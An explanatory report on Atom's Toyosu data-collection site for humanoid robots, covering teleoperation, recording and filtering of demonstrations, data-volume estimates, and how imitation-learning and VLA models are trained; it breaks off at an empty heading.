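# Atom's Physical AI Foundry: a humanoid-robot data-collection site in Toyosu, Tokyo

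## What Atom opened in Toyosu, and why robots need such a place

The Atom Physical AI Foundry is a site in Toyosu, on Tokyo's waterfront, for collecting the data that humanoid robots learn from. The Japanese startup Atom (ATOM Inc.) opened it on 26 August 2026. Atom is developing a robot with two arms and two legs, and wants it to pick, sort and supply parts in warehouses and factories without a person at the controls. To do this, the robot needs a model, which is software that turns sensor readings into movements, and the model needs examples of the work to learn from. People at the Foundry produce these examples by steering robots through tasks by remote control while computers record what the robots sense and how they move.

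Cloud Watch's *アトムが豊洲にデータ収集拠点「フィジカルAIファウンドリ」を開設 国産ヒューマノイドAIロボットの基幹産業化へ取り組む* (2026) reported the opening two days later. Its headline links the site to the much larger aim of turning Japanese-made humanoids into a core industry. In a press release of 9 September, Atom (2026) described the Foundry more modestly, as a base for collecting and preparing data. The company plans to have its own humanoid repeat tasks it expects to meet in industry, under uniform recording conditions, until the dataset is good enough to train a model on. The name "foundry" suits the way Atom describes data as a manufactured product, as in a release of 24 November (Atom, 2026) that called the site a development base that produces training data.

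Atom does not give the floor area, the number of robots or operators, or a list of partners working on the site in either release. It lists its own address as Mebks Toyosu, a building in the same district, but does not say that the Foundry is there. It announced a partnership with the bearing maker NSK on the day the Foundry opened, but does not connect that agreement with the Foundry's daily work. It is also unclear which robots the operators now steer. The plan is to use Atom's own machine, the ATOM HUMANOID, but on 23 October *すごいベンチャー【2】アトム／2足歩行ロボットを国内で量産* (Yokoyama, 2026), a company profile for the business magazine Toyo Keizai, still captioned a picture of it "humanoid robot under development".

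NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）*, a set of project summaries, describes the plan in more detail. NEDO, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, is a public agency that supports Atom's project through GENIAC, a government programme for AI foundation models. Atom plans to have people operate real robots remotely and to store the robots' visual, force and joint data. It aims for 30 robots and 10,000 valid hours, meaning hours of recording that pass quality checks and can be used for training, by August 2027. By September 2029, it aims for a cumulative 200 robots and 150,000 valid hours. It also plans to open part of the site to outsiders.

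Under the same timetable, Atom prepares its first robots, first model and collection equipment from October 2026 onward, after the opening. Atom reports no recorded hours in either of its autumn releases. The August opening therefore looks like the start of a build-up rather than the start of full output.

### The company

Atom is named after *Tetsuwan Atom*, Osamu Tezuka's manga about a robot boy, known in English as *Astro Boy*. Shunsuke Aoki started the company in November 2025. *創業半年で30億円調達､｢2足歩行ロボット｣を日本で量産へ､Turing共同創業者が挑む｢アトム｣の野望* (Yokoyama, 2026) reports that Aoki earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, an American centre of self-driving research, then co-founded the Japanese self-driving company Turing and was its chief technology officer. Aoki told the magazine that after one big success at Turing, it was time to try for a bigger one.

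The company is small, though it had raised about 3 billion yen by May 2026. In the October profile, Yokoyama lists its staff as "15 / 29" without labelling the numbers. At most a few dozen people, then, are trying to build a walking robot, the model that runs it and the operation that collects the model's training data. Atom presents this combination as its strength, because engineers who find a fault in one part can go straight to changing another. But a delay in the robot can also hold up data collection, which can in turn hold up the model.

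### The terms

Physical AI is AI that senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine. Beyond Next Ventures, a venture firm that co-led Atom's first large funding round, describes physical AI in *Announcement of Our Investment in ATOM* (2026) as the technology robots use to perceive their surroundings, make decisions and carry out tasks. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text, a physical AI system produces motion and has to cope with the motion's effects on the objects around it.

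A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape. Atom plans to give its humanoid two arms, two legs, five-fingered hands and force sensors. Ordinary industrial robots are very good at one fixed job, but they depend on special equipment and on jigs, frames that hold each part in exactly the same place, and they work poorly when the products or steps keep changing. People now do that kind of work, in buildings laid out for people. Atom believes a humanoid could take it over without a costly rebuilding of the site.

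Others in the same government programme take a different view. Muso Action, which wants to automate warehouse picking, is developing an arm on a slider with no more than ten joints, and expects it to draw about 400 watts, compared with 1,500 for a humanoid. A model must also learn to control every extra joint, so choosing a humanoid increases the amount of data needed.

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements, from nearby or at a distance. A demonstration is one recorded performance of a task, and it can be very short. In *ロボット基盤モデルへの取組み*, a talk for Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), Domae (2026) described how a colleague adapted an existing robot model with 1,100 demonstrations, averaging about 20 seconds each and totaling about six hours. Training a model to reproduce the actions in demonstrations is called imitation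 learning.

The model in that example was a robot foundation model, a large model that engineers first train on varied robot data and then adapt to particular jobs. Atom wants to build its own and is considering two types. The first is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bearing in the tray", and outputs arm and finger movements. Atom plans to add touch and force to the inputs, which makes sense for assembly work because it is hard to tell from a camera image how firmly a part sits in its hole.

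The second is a world model, which predicts how the robot and its surroundings will change after an action. If the hand pushes the edge of the tray, for example, the model should predict that the tray slides. Atom intends to use the Foundry's dataset to develop both the world model and the VLA, which outputs the robot's next movement.

### The missing robot data

A language model learns largely by predicting the next word of a text, and its builders were lucky that people had already put an enormous amount of text on the internet for their own reasons. Any sentence can be used for training, because the model can predict each word from the words before it and check the prediction against the word that actually follows.

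A robot model needs a different kind of pair, which matches what the cameras, force sensors and joints registered at a given moment with the movement a competent operator made next. Hardly anybody had a reason to record such pairs, let alone publish them. A video of someone packing a box shows the order of the steps and how the objects move, but not how hard the fingers pressed. It also shows human joints, which differ from the robot's in number, range and position, so it does not contain the commands that would make a robot do the same thing. Pictures and text from the internet can help a model recognise a bearing or interpret the word "tray", but they do not supply the movement to make next.

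Domae, who leads a research team at AIST, described the same difficulty in March 2026. The quality and quantity of data matter most for a foundation model, but action data, which someone has to go out and collect, remains scarce compared with images, language and speech. Too little of it is open to other researchers. Domae also showed a figure suggesting that robots lack about 100,000 years' worth of real-world data compared with the language and image data on the internet.

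The 100,000-year gap is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since it depends on how one converts text and pictures into time. Atom wants to collect 150,000 valid hours by September 2029, which is about 17 years of continuous recording, or roughly one six-thousandth of the gap. If a capable robot needed all 100,000 years of data, neither the Foundry nor any other site of its kind could collect enough.

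Useful robots probably need far less than 100,000 years of data. In Domae's own example, six hours were enough to build a system that acts on spoken or written instructions, because it started from an existing model. AIRoA's *AIを用いた汎用ロボット開発加速に向けた学習向けのロボット動作データセットの構築およびロボット基盤モデルへの応用可能性への検証についての調査* cites a case between these figures: π0, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded at everyday tasks after training on 10,000 hours. AIRoA, the AI Robot Association, is a Japanese body that plans an open dataset of 100,000 hours. Atom's first milestone is 10,000 hours, the same amount used for π0. Atom may not get the same result, because the robots, tasks and recording quality differ, but π0's success makes the milestone sensible. Atom also wants robots for only a few jobs in logistics and manufacturing, while the 100,000-year figure is for a robot that could do almost anything.

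According to AIRoA, Japan has the engineering skill in industrial robots but lacks the data for AI-driven ones. Conventional factory robots produce little useful data because they run a fixed program on parts that always arrive in the same position. A year of logs from such a robot contains the same few motions, so a model can learn very little from them about handling a part that lies at an odd angle or a box that gives way under the fingers.

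Atom also cannot wait for humanoids in the field to supply the recordings. In self-driving, Aoki's former field, a company can put cameras and sensors in cars that people would be driving anyway, and every trip yields an example of competent driving. Humanoids have no equivalent source of data, because companies will not put them to work until they are useful, and they will not become useful without data from work. Telexistence, a robot maker in the same government programme, calls this circular problem the field's structural bottleneck. Its solution, similar to Atom's, is to build a place that reproduces the working environment and record there first.

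A purpose-built site also gives operators more control. They can repeat one task many times, change a single thing between attempts, and discard a bad recording without stopping a production line. However, a rehearsed task is tidier than a real one, and Atom's targets allow for this. By September 2029, Atom wants its robot to succeed in 90% of attempts under conditions the robot has trained on, but in only 75% in surroundings that are new to it. Atom plans to measure both on its own benchmark.

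The other drawback is expense, because each hour of data takes an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time. The five companies behind a separate centre in Narashino, east of Tokyo, pooled their resources for this reason, and Jiji Press' *Japanese Firms Launch AI School for Humanoid Robots* says the work is difficult for a single company. That centre began full operation the day the Foundry opened. Atom has suppliers, lenders and public support, but it intends to handle every step from collection to testing in-house.

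That sequence is a loop. An operator steers a robot through a task, such as picking parts for an assembly, while computers record images, forces and joint positions. Atom's staff turn the usable recordings into a dataset, and its engineers train the VLA and the world model on it. They then load the trained model into the humanoid and test whether it can do the task alone. If it can, the robot moves on to a workplace, in logistics first and in manufacturing later, where Atom plans to track how often it succeeds, how often a person has to step in and how long each cycle takes. When the robot fails at something, the engineers change what the operators record next, and the work returns to Toyosu. Aoki says in Atom's September release that the speed of this loop is central to the competition between humanoid makers.

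## How an operator's movements become usable training data

One of the jobs Atom plans for its robot is kitting, which means gathering the parts for one assembly in a tray. Suppose an operator in Toyosu spends twenty seconds steering the robot to pick a bearing out of a bin and set it in its slot. A model can learn from this only if the computers recorded what the robot sensed and did, aligned the measurements in time and attached the right instruction.

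Atom has confirmed only the outline of this process. NEDO's project summary covers the remote operation and the recording of vision, force and joint data, and Atom's September release covers the repetition of tasks under matched conditions. Neither document describes the controls, how Atom converts human movements into robot movements, or how finished recordings are checked. The best guide to those steps is how other teams do them, though Atom may do some differently.

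### At the controls

Many operators wear a virtual-reality headset and hold a controller in each hand. The headset shows the view from the robot's cameras, and the robot's hands follow the controllers. Others use a leader arm, a light copy of the robot's arm with a sensor in every joint. When the operator bends the copy, the real arm bends to the same angles. A simpler device, the SpaceMouse, is a desktop knob that the operator pushes and twists to steer the robot's hand.

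The trigger on an ordinary controller can open and close a grip but cannot control five fingers separately, so operators of robots with human-like hands often wear gloves that measure how far each finger bends. Gloves or a similar device are likely at the Foundry, given Atom's plan for five-fingered hands.

None of these devices is clearly best. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) reports on 12 university students who gave demonstrations with a VR system, with a SpaceMouse and by moving the robot's arm by hand. It found no statistically significant difference between VR and the SpaceMouse, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate one.

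*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a paper by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team on the website of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, draws on more than 200,000 hours of data collection. It recommends matching the operator's device to the task and the length of the shift. Operators watching a screen worked for about 62 minutes before they felt discomfort, compared with 19 minutes in VR. But a headset lets operators look around by turning their heads, which helps when the robot has to move its whole body.

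How the controls divide up the body also affects how fast an operator can work. If the hand controllers also have to move the base, waist and head, the operator must keep switching modes, and the robot moves one part at a time. In the Maniformer tests, people picked an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot, with 30 trials for each control scheme. The median time was 35.7 seconds when the hand controllers did everything. It fell to 26.7 seconds when software moved the waist automatically, and to 16.7 seconds when the headset also controlled the base and head. Atom also has to control a robot's legs. It plans to combine its model with whole-body control, software that coordinates all the joints at once. An operator will probably need similar help, since nobody can steer ten fingers and keep a robot balanced by hand.

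### Turning human movements into robot movements

A leader arm shaped like the robot's arm makes the conversion easy because each joint has a counterpart. With a headset and controllers, the system tracks only where the operator's hands are and which way they point. Software then calculates the shoulder, elbow and wrist angles that would put the robot's hand in the corresponding place, a process called inverse kinematics. The calculation can have several answers, just as a person can touch a table with the elbow high or low, and sometimes it has none.

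The software also needs a rule for what "the corresponding place" means. Under absolute mapping, every position of the operator's hand always stands for the same position of the robot's:

*robot target = fixed offset + scale × hand position*

(The full calculation also rotates the operator's directions into the robot's.) Under relative mapping, only movement counts, and it counts from the moment the operator presses a button known as a clutch:

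*robot target = robot position at the press + scale × hand movement since the press*

With a scale of 0.5, the robot's hand moves 10 centimetres when the operator's hand moves 20. The operator can release the clutch, return their arm to a comfortable position and press again, much as one lifts a computer mouse at the edge of the desk. The Maniformer team prefers absolute mapping for long, continuous movements and relative mapping for small work areas or frequent repositioning. Relative mapping with a small scale suits lowering the bearing into its slot, because it also shrinks the operator's tremor.

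Under either rule, the robot can make only the movements its body allows. The same team tested computer models of 25 two-armed robots to see how often an arm could reach a point above a table with the hand at the required angle. With the hand pointing roughly downward, as picking from a bin requires, the humanoid reached 52% of the combinations of point and angle at its best table height, while table-mounted arms reached 80%. Atom's arms may do better or worse. The team also found that letting the shoulder shift by up to 15 centimetres, as a moving waist allows, made the reachable area 3.4 to 5.5 times larger.

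People also move too fast for some robots. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), participants tracing a circle often exceeded the speed limit of the robot's hand when they had no feedback about it. With visual or touch feedback, they increasingly stayed within the limit, although attending to the feedback probably added to their workload.

Delay causes a less obvious problem, adding detours to the recordings of successful attempts. If the robot's hand travels at 30 centimetres a second and the video arrives 200 milliseconds late, the hand is already 6 centimetres past the point where the operator sees it. The operator overshoots the bearing, stops, waits for the picture to catch up and comes back. The Maniformer team recommends keeping the total delay below about 100 milliseconds and measuring it with a person in the loop. Engineers who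 time only their software can miss most of the delay, because a smoothing filter that runs in less than a millisecond can make the robot's motion trail the operator's by over 200 milliseconds.

The missing sense of touch is harder to fix. A person putting a bearing into a slot feels the rim and adjusts without thinking. An operator with a headset and ordinary controllers can only see that the bearing has stopped moving, and by then the robot may be pressing hard. XNOVA, a company in Atom's government programme, plans to send the force back to the operator's hands for work with power tools. Another solution is to make the robot yield when something pushes against it. In the Maniformer team's tests on tasks with sustained or constrained contact, this yielding control succeeded every time, compared with 80–87% for stiff control, and reduced the peak contact force by 55–71%. Stiff control was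 adequate for simple picking and placing. The lack of touch may therefore cause few problems in Atom's first jobs, which are in logistics, but it will matter in the assembly work Atom wants to move on to.

### What the computers record

While the bearing moves from bin to tray, several devices take measurements at once. Atom has named only some of them, as the following table shows.

| Recording | In the bearing example | Atom's plans |
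|---|---|---|
| Images | The bin, the tray and the robot's hands from one or more cameras | Confirmed |
| Joint state | The angle of each joint, and often its speed | Confirmed |
| Force | How hard the bearing presses against the slot | Confirmed |
| Touch | Where the bearing meets the fingertips, and whether it slips | Planned as a model input |
| Commands | Where the control system told each joint to go | Not mentioned, but general practice |
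| Instruction | "Put the bearing in the tray" | Planned as a model input |

Storing both commands and joint angles is useful because they differ at the most informative moments. If the bearing catches on the rim, the command continues downward while the joints stop moving, and the gap between them shows that the robot is pushing.

Touch is the rarest of these recordings. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 310,000 teleoperated demonstrations from six types of robot, of which roughly 12,000, or 4%, include touch. The title of Atom's project in NEDO's list of selected projects specifies a model with a sense of touch, so Atom will have to produce much of this data itself. But touch sensors on the robot do not let the operator feel what it touches. Unless the operator's hands also receive feedback, the recordings will contain touch signals that played no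 part in the operator's decisions, and a model will have more trouble learning how to use them.

The measurements then have to share a timeline. A camera might take 30 pictures a second while a force sensor takes several hundred readings, and each device may have its own clock. The usual method is to stamp every measurement with the time, choose a single series of times, and take the nearest or interpolated value from each device for each of them. If the camera's stamps are a tenth of a second late, the dataset will pair the command to close the fingers with a picture of a hand still 3 centimetres from the bearing. The model then learns to grip too early, even though the operator moved correctly and the video shows no fault.

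*Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator* (Azizi, Sla and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of the whole pipeline. One person with one controller drives a wheeled robot, moves its arm and starts the recording. Software then filters out bad images, aligns the measurements and exports a dataset. In a test, the robot carried a bottle from one surface to another, and the software picked out corrupted video frames. This is evidence that the steps can run automatically, but the demonstrations were too short to show whether the pipeline would keep working through months of shifts.

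Collecting data on several robots adds the problem of calibration. Every joint sensor needs a zero point, and if two robots have different ones, the same recorded numbers describe different postures. With the hand 60 centimetres from the shoulder, a two-degree error at the shoulder shifts it by about 2 centimetres, enough to miss the slot. In the Maniformer experiments, a trained model failed all 30 trials on a miscalibrated robot. A model trained on data with mixed calibrations did better, succeeding 66.7% of the time if some of the data matched the robot it ran on and 26.7% if none did. Atom plans to collect data on dozens of robots while still changing their design, so recording each robot's calibration could keep much of its old data usable.

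A recording can lack crucial information even when every device works. An operator standing beside the robot may see a bearing that the wall of the bin hides from the robot's cameras. If the operator reaches for it with the left arm, the recording shows the robot reaching left for no visible reason. Maniformer found that a model trained to choose an arm did no better than chance, 50%, until the demonstrations included the robot looking for the object first. The model then chose correctly every time. Operators should therefore see only what the robot sees, and move its cameras when they need a better view.

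### Cutting, labelling and rejecting

A recording session contains many attempts, with pauses while someone puts the bearings back. Operators or software cut it into episodes, each normally holding one demonstration. The episode for the bearing might start when the hand leaves its resting position and end when it lets go above the tray. Ending the episode too early leaves out the release, while ending it too late may teach the model to stand idle. Episodes tend to be short, and those in the collection that Hou and colleagues published average about 12 seconds.

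Someone then attaches a description to the episode. It includes at least the instruction and whether the attempt succeeded, and it may divide the episode into reaching, gripping and placing. Hou and colleagues described every demonstration in detail in ordinary language. Mistakes in the description matter as much as mistakes in the sensor data, because if the label names the wrong part, the model learns to fetch the wrong thing even from a flawless movement.

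The next step is deciding which trials to keep. *PUPPET* (2026), which describes a platform for remote robot control, notes that no established standard exists for validating this kind of data. The platform automatically checks each trial for completeness, gaps in time, implausible signals and behaviour that does not fit the task. The thresholds are a matter of judgement. One rule sends a trial for review when more than 90% of the samples for the robot's hand are missing, so a trial missing 80% would pass that rule. Another team could reasonably set a much stricter limit and count far fewer hours from the same sessions.

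Catching faults before recording starts can save an operator from spending an hour collecting faulty data. The system in *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) allows a recording to begin only when the robot, sensors and recording equipment pass a set of readiness checks. It also shows staff the state of the network, battery and cameras.

The Japanese data company FastLabel sells help with the same problem. *フィジカルAIの実現へ FastLabelが「高品質なデータ」で変えるロボット開発の現場*, a sponsored article in Nikkei Business Online Special, says that missing video, communication delays and sensor faults are often discovered only after a session, when the work has already been wasted. Collection is also hard to expand because it requires people who can type commands and deal with errors. To address these problems, FastLabel released an open-source application called OpenLUTRA on 28 May 2026. The company says that non-specialists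 can run it, and that it monitors the equipment live and tells the operator at once whether a saved recording meets the quality standard. It uses ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, so that it can work with many machines. The article reports praise from visitors to a trade show but gives no measurement of how many hours the tool saves. Atom has not said whether it uses OpenLUTRA.

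These automatic checks find broken recordings more easily than clumsy ones. Operators differ in skill and habit. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that novices usually move more slowly, make more errors and give less stable demonstrations. Skilled or not, operators may also do the same task differently. One lifts the bearing high over the wall of the bin, while another slides it along the edge. Both succeed, but a model trained on both has to handle two different movements for the same image.

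Extra movements in demonstrations carry over to the trained model. The Maniformer team found that models kept about 90% of the additional path length in demonstrations with detours. When 80% of the training data contained detours, the robot took 29% longer. Models kept only 45% of the extra jerkiness, so jerky demonstrations do less harm than roundabout ones. The team recommends selecting demonstrations by the directness, smoothness and duration of the movement as well as by success. It makes an exception for movements that gather information, such as leaning over to look into the bin, which a crude filter for detours would remove.

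*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* proposes assessing each episode and giving the operator feedback immediately, because filtering the data afterwards does not improve the next demonstration. Changing the display can also help. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices controlled a robot hand while seeing different pictures of it. They succeeded in 320 of 600 trials when they saw its real shape, and in 441 when they saw a simplified picture that emphasised the thumb and index finger. But the better demonstrations did not always produce the better model. Among the novices' datasets, the one collected with the simplified picture gave the worst results with one type of model and the best with another. A site that judged its data only by the operators' success rate would have missed this difference.

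Rejected recordings need not be deleted either. Hou and colleagues include failures in their dataset and train part of their system to avoid them. A recording of a dropped bearing may be worth keeping if its sensor data is clean and correctly labelled, but one with half its video missing probably is not, even if the placement was perfect.

The only detail Atom gives about its method is that it records under matched conditions. Keeping the cameras, lighting and calibration the same makes it easier for engineers to spot a strange recording and trace a change in performance to its cause. The bearings should still lie in different positions, or the robot will learn to pick them up only from the exact positions used in training.

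### How many robots and people the targets require

Atom's targets in NEDO's summary are 10,000 hours and 30 robots by August 2027, then 150,000 valid hours and a cumulative 200 robots by September 2029. The word "valid" appears only with the later figure, but it makes sense to read the earlier one the same way. The summary does not include the checks an hour has to pass to count as valid.

A rough calculation shows what the targets involve. Assume that each robot works 250 days a year and records for 6 hours a day, and that 70% of the recordings pass. Each robot then yields

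250 × 6 × 0.7 = 1,050 valid hours a year.

These are assumptions, since Atom has published no figures for its output, but they are roughly consistent with another company's plan. MW, a housing firm in the same programme, expects 50,000 hours a year from 50 booths, or 1,000 hours per booth.

At this rate, the first 10,000 hours take 9.5 robot-years. If collection runs for the ten months from October 2026, Atom needs an average of 11 or 12 robots, well below the 30 it has by the end. If robots or software delay serious collection until March 2027, leaving five months, it needs an average of 23.

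Collecting the remaining 140,000 hours is much harder. Atom has 25 months to do it. One robot yields about 2,190 valid hours in that time, so Atom needs an average of 64 robots collecting data. That number depends heavily on how many recordings pass. The last column of the next table gives the number of operators needed if each records for 4 hours per working day.

| Share of recordings that pass | Valid hours per robot per year | Robots collecting, on average | Operators |
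|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,350 | 50 | 75 |
| 70% | 1,050 | 64 | 96 |
| 50% | 750 | 90 | 134 |
| 30% | 450 | 149 | 224 |

Quality control thus has a direct price in machines. Raising the pass rate from 50% to 70% would free 26 robots.

Whether Atom can keep 64 robots collecting at once depends on when the robots arrive. If the fleet grows steadily from 30 to 200, it averages 115 robots, and a little over half must be collecting at any time. If it stays at 30 for the first year and grows to 200 over the last 13 months, the average drops to 74, and about 86% must be collecting. NEDO's summary also assigns Atom's robots to workplace trials. Atom intends to gather data there too, but it has not said whether those hours count towards the 150,000.

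In its November release, Atom said it aims to deliver 200 robots in 2027 alone. This target is separate from the cumulative 200 in NEDO's summary, which has a deadline about 21 months after the end of 2027. A robot delivered to a customer adds no hours at the Foundry unless the customer agrees to collect data with it.

The assumption of 6 recorded hours a day may be too high. If a demonstration lasts 20 seconds and putting the bearings back takes another 10, recording 6 hours of demonstrations occupies the robot for 9 hours, which is longer than a normal shift. Atom would need two shifts or a way to reset the task without stopping the robot.

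Four hours of recording per operator is also a guess, but a full day at the controls is unlikely because discomfort sets in after 19 minutes in VR or 62 minutes at a screen. On the middle assumptions, Atom pays for almost three hours of an operator's time to get one valid hour, and needs about 96 operators, not counting the people who reset bins, label episodes or repair robots. That is more than three times the company's present staff, even using 29, the larger of Yokoyama's two staff figures.

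New operators will need time to become productive. The Maniformer team followed six people who started at about 180–400 successful items an hour and reached 790–1,030 after five to seven weeks. A count of valid hours doesn't show this improvement, because a slow hour that passes the checks counts the same as a fast one. Outsiders could judge the growth of Atom's dataset much better if the company also reported the number of successful demonstrations and the variety of tasks.

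## How a robot learns to act from the recordings

Suppose the Foundry has collected thousands of demonstrations of moving bearings from bin to tray. Atom's engineers then need a model that takes in images of a new bin and produces the movements an operator would have made. According to NEDO's summary and Atom's September release, the company plans to build a VLA that also uses force and touch, and a world model. Atom has not published the design, size or test results of either, but other teams have explained how they build theirs.

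### Copying the operator

Every moment of a demonstration pairs an input (images, joint state and instruction) with the operator's next action, such as closing the fingers by three degrees. From the input, the model calculates how probable each possible action is, using a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters to make the operators' actions as probable as possible:

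*maximise the sum, over all recorded moments, of log P(recorded action | images, robot state, instruction)*

P is the probability the model gives to the action, and the vertical bar means "given". The logarithm heavily penalizes giving the operator's action a very low probability. A probability of 0.5 at one moment adds −0.7 to the sum, while a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6.

The formula doesn't measure whether the bearing ends up in the tray, so a model can match the operators at 99 moments out of 100 and drop the part at the hundredth. The formula also rewards the model for copying bad habits, which is why the trained robots repeated the detours in the Maniformer team's demonstrations.

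Another problem is that operators do the same task in different ways. A simple model outputs a single action for each input, and engineers train it to minimise the squared distance from the recorded action. If a post stands between the bin and the tray, and half the operators pass it on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average squared error runs between the two routes, into the post. A better model gives both routes a high probability and then picks one.

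### Why small errors grow

During training, every image comes from a demonstration, so the hand is always roughly where a competent operator put it. When the robot works alone, its last movement determines the next image. If the hand drifts a centimetre to the left, the camera shows a view that operators seldom produced. The model has few examples of what to do there, so its next movement is likely to be worse, and the one after that worse again, a problem engineers call compounding error.

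If the model outputs ten actions a second, a 20-second task takes 200 actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of taking the hand off course, the robot finishes without a slip 82% of the time (0.999 to the power of 200). At a 1% chance, that falls to 13%.

What happens after a slip matters just as much. If the robot never finds its way back, the average number of steps it spends off course is at most

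*ε × T × (T + 1) / 2*

where ε is the chance of a slip at each step and T is the number of steps. With ε at 0.1% and T at 200, the limit is 20 steps, and for a task twice as long it is 80. If the robot always recovers within ten steps, the limit drops to ε × T × 10, which is 2 steps for the shorter task and 4 for the longer one. Long tasks therefore depend heavily on recovery.

One way to reduce the problem is to make fewer choices. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes a model from Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's American research laboratory, that predicts 16 steps at once, or 1.6 seconds of movement. The robot carries out the first eight, takes new images and predicts the next 16. A 20-second task then needs 25 choices instead of 200. Predicting sequences also helps with pauses in the recordings. If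 an operator waited for half a second above the bin, a model that predicts one step at a time may keep receiving the same image and never move on. A sequence can include the end of the pause. While it carries out the eight steps, however, the robot does not react to new images for 0.8 seconds, so it misses the bearing if the bearing rolls away in that time.

Another remedy is to record corrections. The robot attempts the task with its trained model, and when it goes off course, an operator takes over and steers it back. The recording shows how to recover from a mistake the robot actually makes, which a skilled operator's demonstrations rarely do. Engineers add the corrections to the dataset, train the model again and repeat the process. The Foundry suits this method because it has operators and robots in one place. Atom has not said whether its operators will take over during an attempt.

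Reinforcement learning trains the robot on the results of its own attempts. The robot tries a task many times and receives a reward, for instance 1 if the bearing lands in its slot and 0 if it does not. Many systems also train a value function, which estimates the chance of success from the current situation. If the estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.4 after a movement, the movement was probably bad, and training makes it less likely. The robot can become better than the operators, since a faster or safer movement earns more reward even if nobody demonstrated it. But every real attempt takes time and wears the machine, and someone or something has to judge whether it succeeded.

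Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, trained a model called π*0.6 on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts, and presented it in November 2025. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest ones, the method more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. This gives Atom a reason not to spend all its robot time on operators' demonstrations. Once a model works fairly well, an hour of corrections and its own attempts may improve it more than another hour of clean teleoperation.

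Others in Atom's government programme have already chosen this approach. According to NEDO's summaries, SB Intuitions plans to use a value function to speed up its robot and to stop it when failure looks likely, so that a remote operator can step in. Atom has not announced any use of reinforcement learning.

### From image to motor command

Engineers usually build a VLA on top of a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text to connect the word "bearing" with what a bearing looks like. Software divides each camera image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction and the angles of the joints, and in Atom's design it will also have to convert the force and touch readings. The network combines the lists and learns in training which ones matter, so that the squares showing the bearing affect the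 movement more than the squares showing the wall.

The last part of the network produces the movement. In the Toyota model, the movement is 20 numbers for each of the 16 steps, or 320 in total. Atom's robot will probably need more per step because it has ten fingers. Some VLAs pick movements from a fixed list, much as a language model picks words, but many now generate the numbers directly by diffusion or flow matching, which suits smooth motion better.

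Flow matching teaches a network to turn random numbers into a sensible movement. Engineers take a recorded movement A and a set of random numbers N, and mix them:

*mixture = (1 − τ) × N + τ × A*

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, τ and the robot's sensor readings, and learns to predict the direction from noise to movement, A − N. For example, if the operator bent a finger joint to 30 degrees and the random starting value is −10, the halfway mixture is 10 and the correct direction is 40. When the robot runs, the software starts from random numbers and follows the predicted direction in small steps. With ten steps and perfect predictions, each step adds 4 degrees, and the joint value goes from −10 to 30.

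π0 uses flow matching, while the Toyota model uses diffusion, which is closely related. A diffusion network learns to predict the noise that engineers mixed into a recorded movement, and the software then removes the noise bit by bit. Both methods can deal with the post between the bin and the tray, because some random starting points lead to the left-hand route and others to the right-hand one. They do not usually calculate log P exactly. They train on a simpler error measure that still pushes the model's movements towards the same spread as the operators'.

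The output is still only a list of targets. For every joint, a fast controller compares the target with the measured angle, often many hundreds of times a second, and sets the motor's turning force, or torque. A common rule is

*torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed*

The stiffness setting determines how hard the robot pushes when something blocks it, so the same VLA output can produce gentle or violent contact.

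A longer job, such as filling a tray with eight different parts, also requires the robot to keep track of what it has done. Google DeepMind (2025) dealt with this in Gemini Robotics 1.5 by having the VLA write intermediate steps in ordinary language before moving. Asked to sort laundry by colour, the model first writes that white clothes go in the white bin, and then that the next step is to pick up the red sweater. Generating the text takes time, so it makes more sense between movements than during one.

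### Keeping a two-legged robot upright

A robot arm bolted to a table can stop in any position, but a two-legged robot may fall over. To stand still, it has to keep its centre of mass above the area its feet cover. If a 60-kilogram robot picks up a 5-kilogram box and holds it half a metre in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre moves forward by almost 4 centimetres. The robot has to start leaning back or taking a step while its arms are still lifting the box.

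Many humanoids divide this work between two systems. The VLA sets target positions for the hands, perhaps ten times a second, and a separate whole-body controller calculates, hundreds of times a second, the joint movements that get them there without a fall. Engineers often train the walking and balance part in simulation, where falls don't damage the robot. They also need fewer demonstrations of balancing, and the controller can keep the robot on its feet if the VLA makes a mistake. But the VLA may set a target that the legs cannot support, and the controller will then put the hand somewhere else.

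Toyota Research Institute (2025) and the American robot maker Boston Dynamics tried a different design on the humanoid Atlas. A single model directly controlled the entire robot and treated the hands and feet almost alike. In their video, Atlas walked, crouched and lifted while packing and sorting, and adjusted when researchers closed the lid of a box or slid the box across the floor. The demonstration shows that one model can do both jobs, but the video includes no success rate or comparison with a divided system.

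Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the product page for its newest VLA, also advertises control of a whole humanoid, including balance while stepping, squatting and bending. Results from the previous version suggest that a task can become much harder when the robot has to use its whole body. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the Apollo humanoid picked things up successfully 76.3% of the time from a shelf and 68.4% from a table, but only 45.7% from the floor. Google DeepMind has not shown that balance caused the difference, and a poor view of the floor could have contributed.

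Atom plans to combine its VLA with whole-body control, which suggests a system with two components, though the company has not said what each one controls. Separating them would be the safer choice for a company with so few engineers and a robot still in development. If Atom changed the weight of a leg, it could retrain the balance controller in simulation and keep much of its data on handling parts.

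### What force and touch add

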